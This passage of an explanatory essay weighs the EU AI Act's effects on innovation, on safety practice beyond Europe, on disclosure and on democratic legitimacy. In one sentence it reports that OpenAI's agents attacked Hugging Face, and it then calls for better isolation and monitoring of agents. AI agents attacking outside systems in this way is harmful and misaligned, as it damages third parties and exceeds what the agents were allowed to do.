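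The critics have better evidence about EU privacy law. The economist Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that the number of new apps entering Google's app store fell by about half after the General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. That makes it reasonable to worry about the AI Act's high-risk rules, which will apply to many small European firms. Investors may already be avoiding companies that will have to follow them. But the duties for systemic-risk models apply to very few European companies, so they can't have held back many.

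### Did it raise safety practice elsewhere?

The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for companies' habit of following EU rules worldwide when separate versions would cost more. Frontier models seem to fit this well, because developers don't want to train a second model just for Europe, and securing a model's weights against theft protects them for users everywhere. Some duties, such as labelling AI-generated images, are easier to confine to Europe.

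So far, though, there is little evidence of a worldwide improvement. The leading developers published safety frameworks in 2023 and 2024, well before the Code, which borrowed from them. The law mainly added a legal duty to follow practices that the more careful companies had already adopted. This is useful if it leads other companies to adopt them too, and xAI did sign the safety chapter.

The Act did not stop the careful companies from retreating. In February 2026, six months after the Act's duties began, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face a year after the company signed the Code. But the Commission could not yet impose fines when either event happened. Now that it can, a better test of the law will be whether developers isolate and monitor their agents more carefully.

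The clearest changes so far are in what companies disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported incidents to the AI Office and answered its questions. More than 180 organisations have signed a separate code on marking AI-generated content. Yicai reports that OpenAI, a signatory, has extended its marking to audio, though it might have done so anyway. State laws in California and New York now require similar disclosures about frontier models, so it will become harder to tell which government's rules caused an improvement.

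### A law that most of the world didn't vote for

The Act has good democratic credentials for regulating models sold in Europe. Europeans elect the Parliament, which approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and ministers from the national governments also approved it. Few people call it undemocratic that foreign companies must meet European rules to sell cars or medicines there.

The case is harder when the effects reach people outside the EU. If OpenAI delays a model everywhere because of a question from EU regulators, a user in Ohio has to wait without having voted for anyone involved. California law already affects Ohioans this way, but they can ask Congress to override it. Still, OpenAI chooses to apply one policy everywhere because that is cheaper. The EU doesn't require it to do so in Ohio, and Congress could still pass its own rules for Americans.

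American policy also affects people abroad. The Commerce Department's order in June cut off access to Fable 5 for Europeans along with everyone else. Trump's tariff threats are meant to change the rules inside Europe, where people can't vote for him. Anyone who objects to the AI Act because it affects outsiders should object at least as strongly to these American measures.

People in Kenya or Brazil have less say than Americans or Europeans. The Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks "at Union level", so a danger confined to Kenya wouldn't count. Kenyans will often benefit anyway, because developers usually release the same model in Nairobi as in Berlin, but European officials have no duty to consider them. An international agreement could give the Kenyan and Brazilian governments a voice, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU is interested in a global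 deal after the American midterms. Kenya's influence would depend on who is invited to negotiate it.
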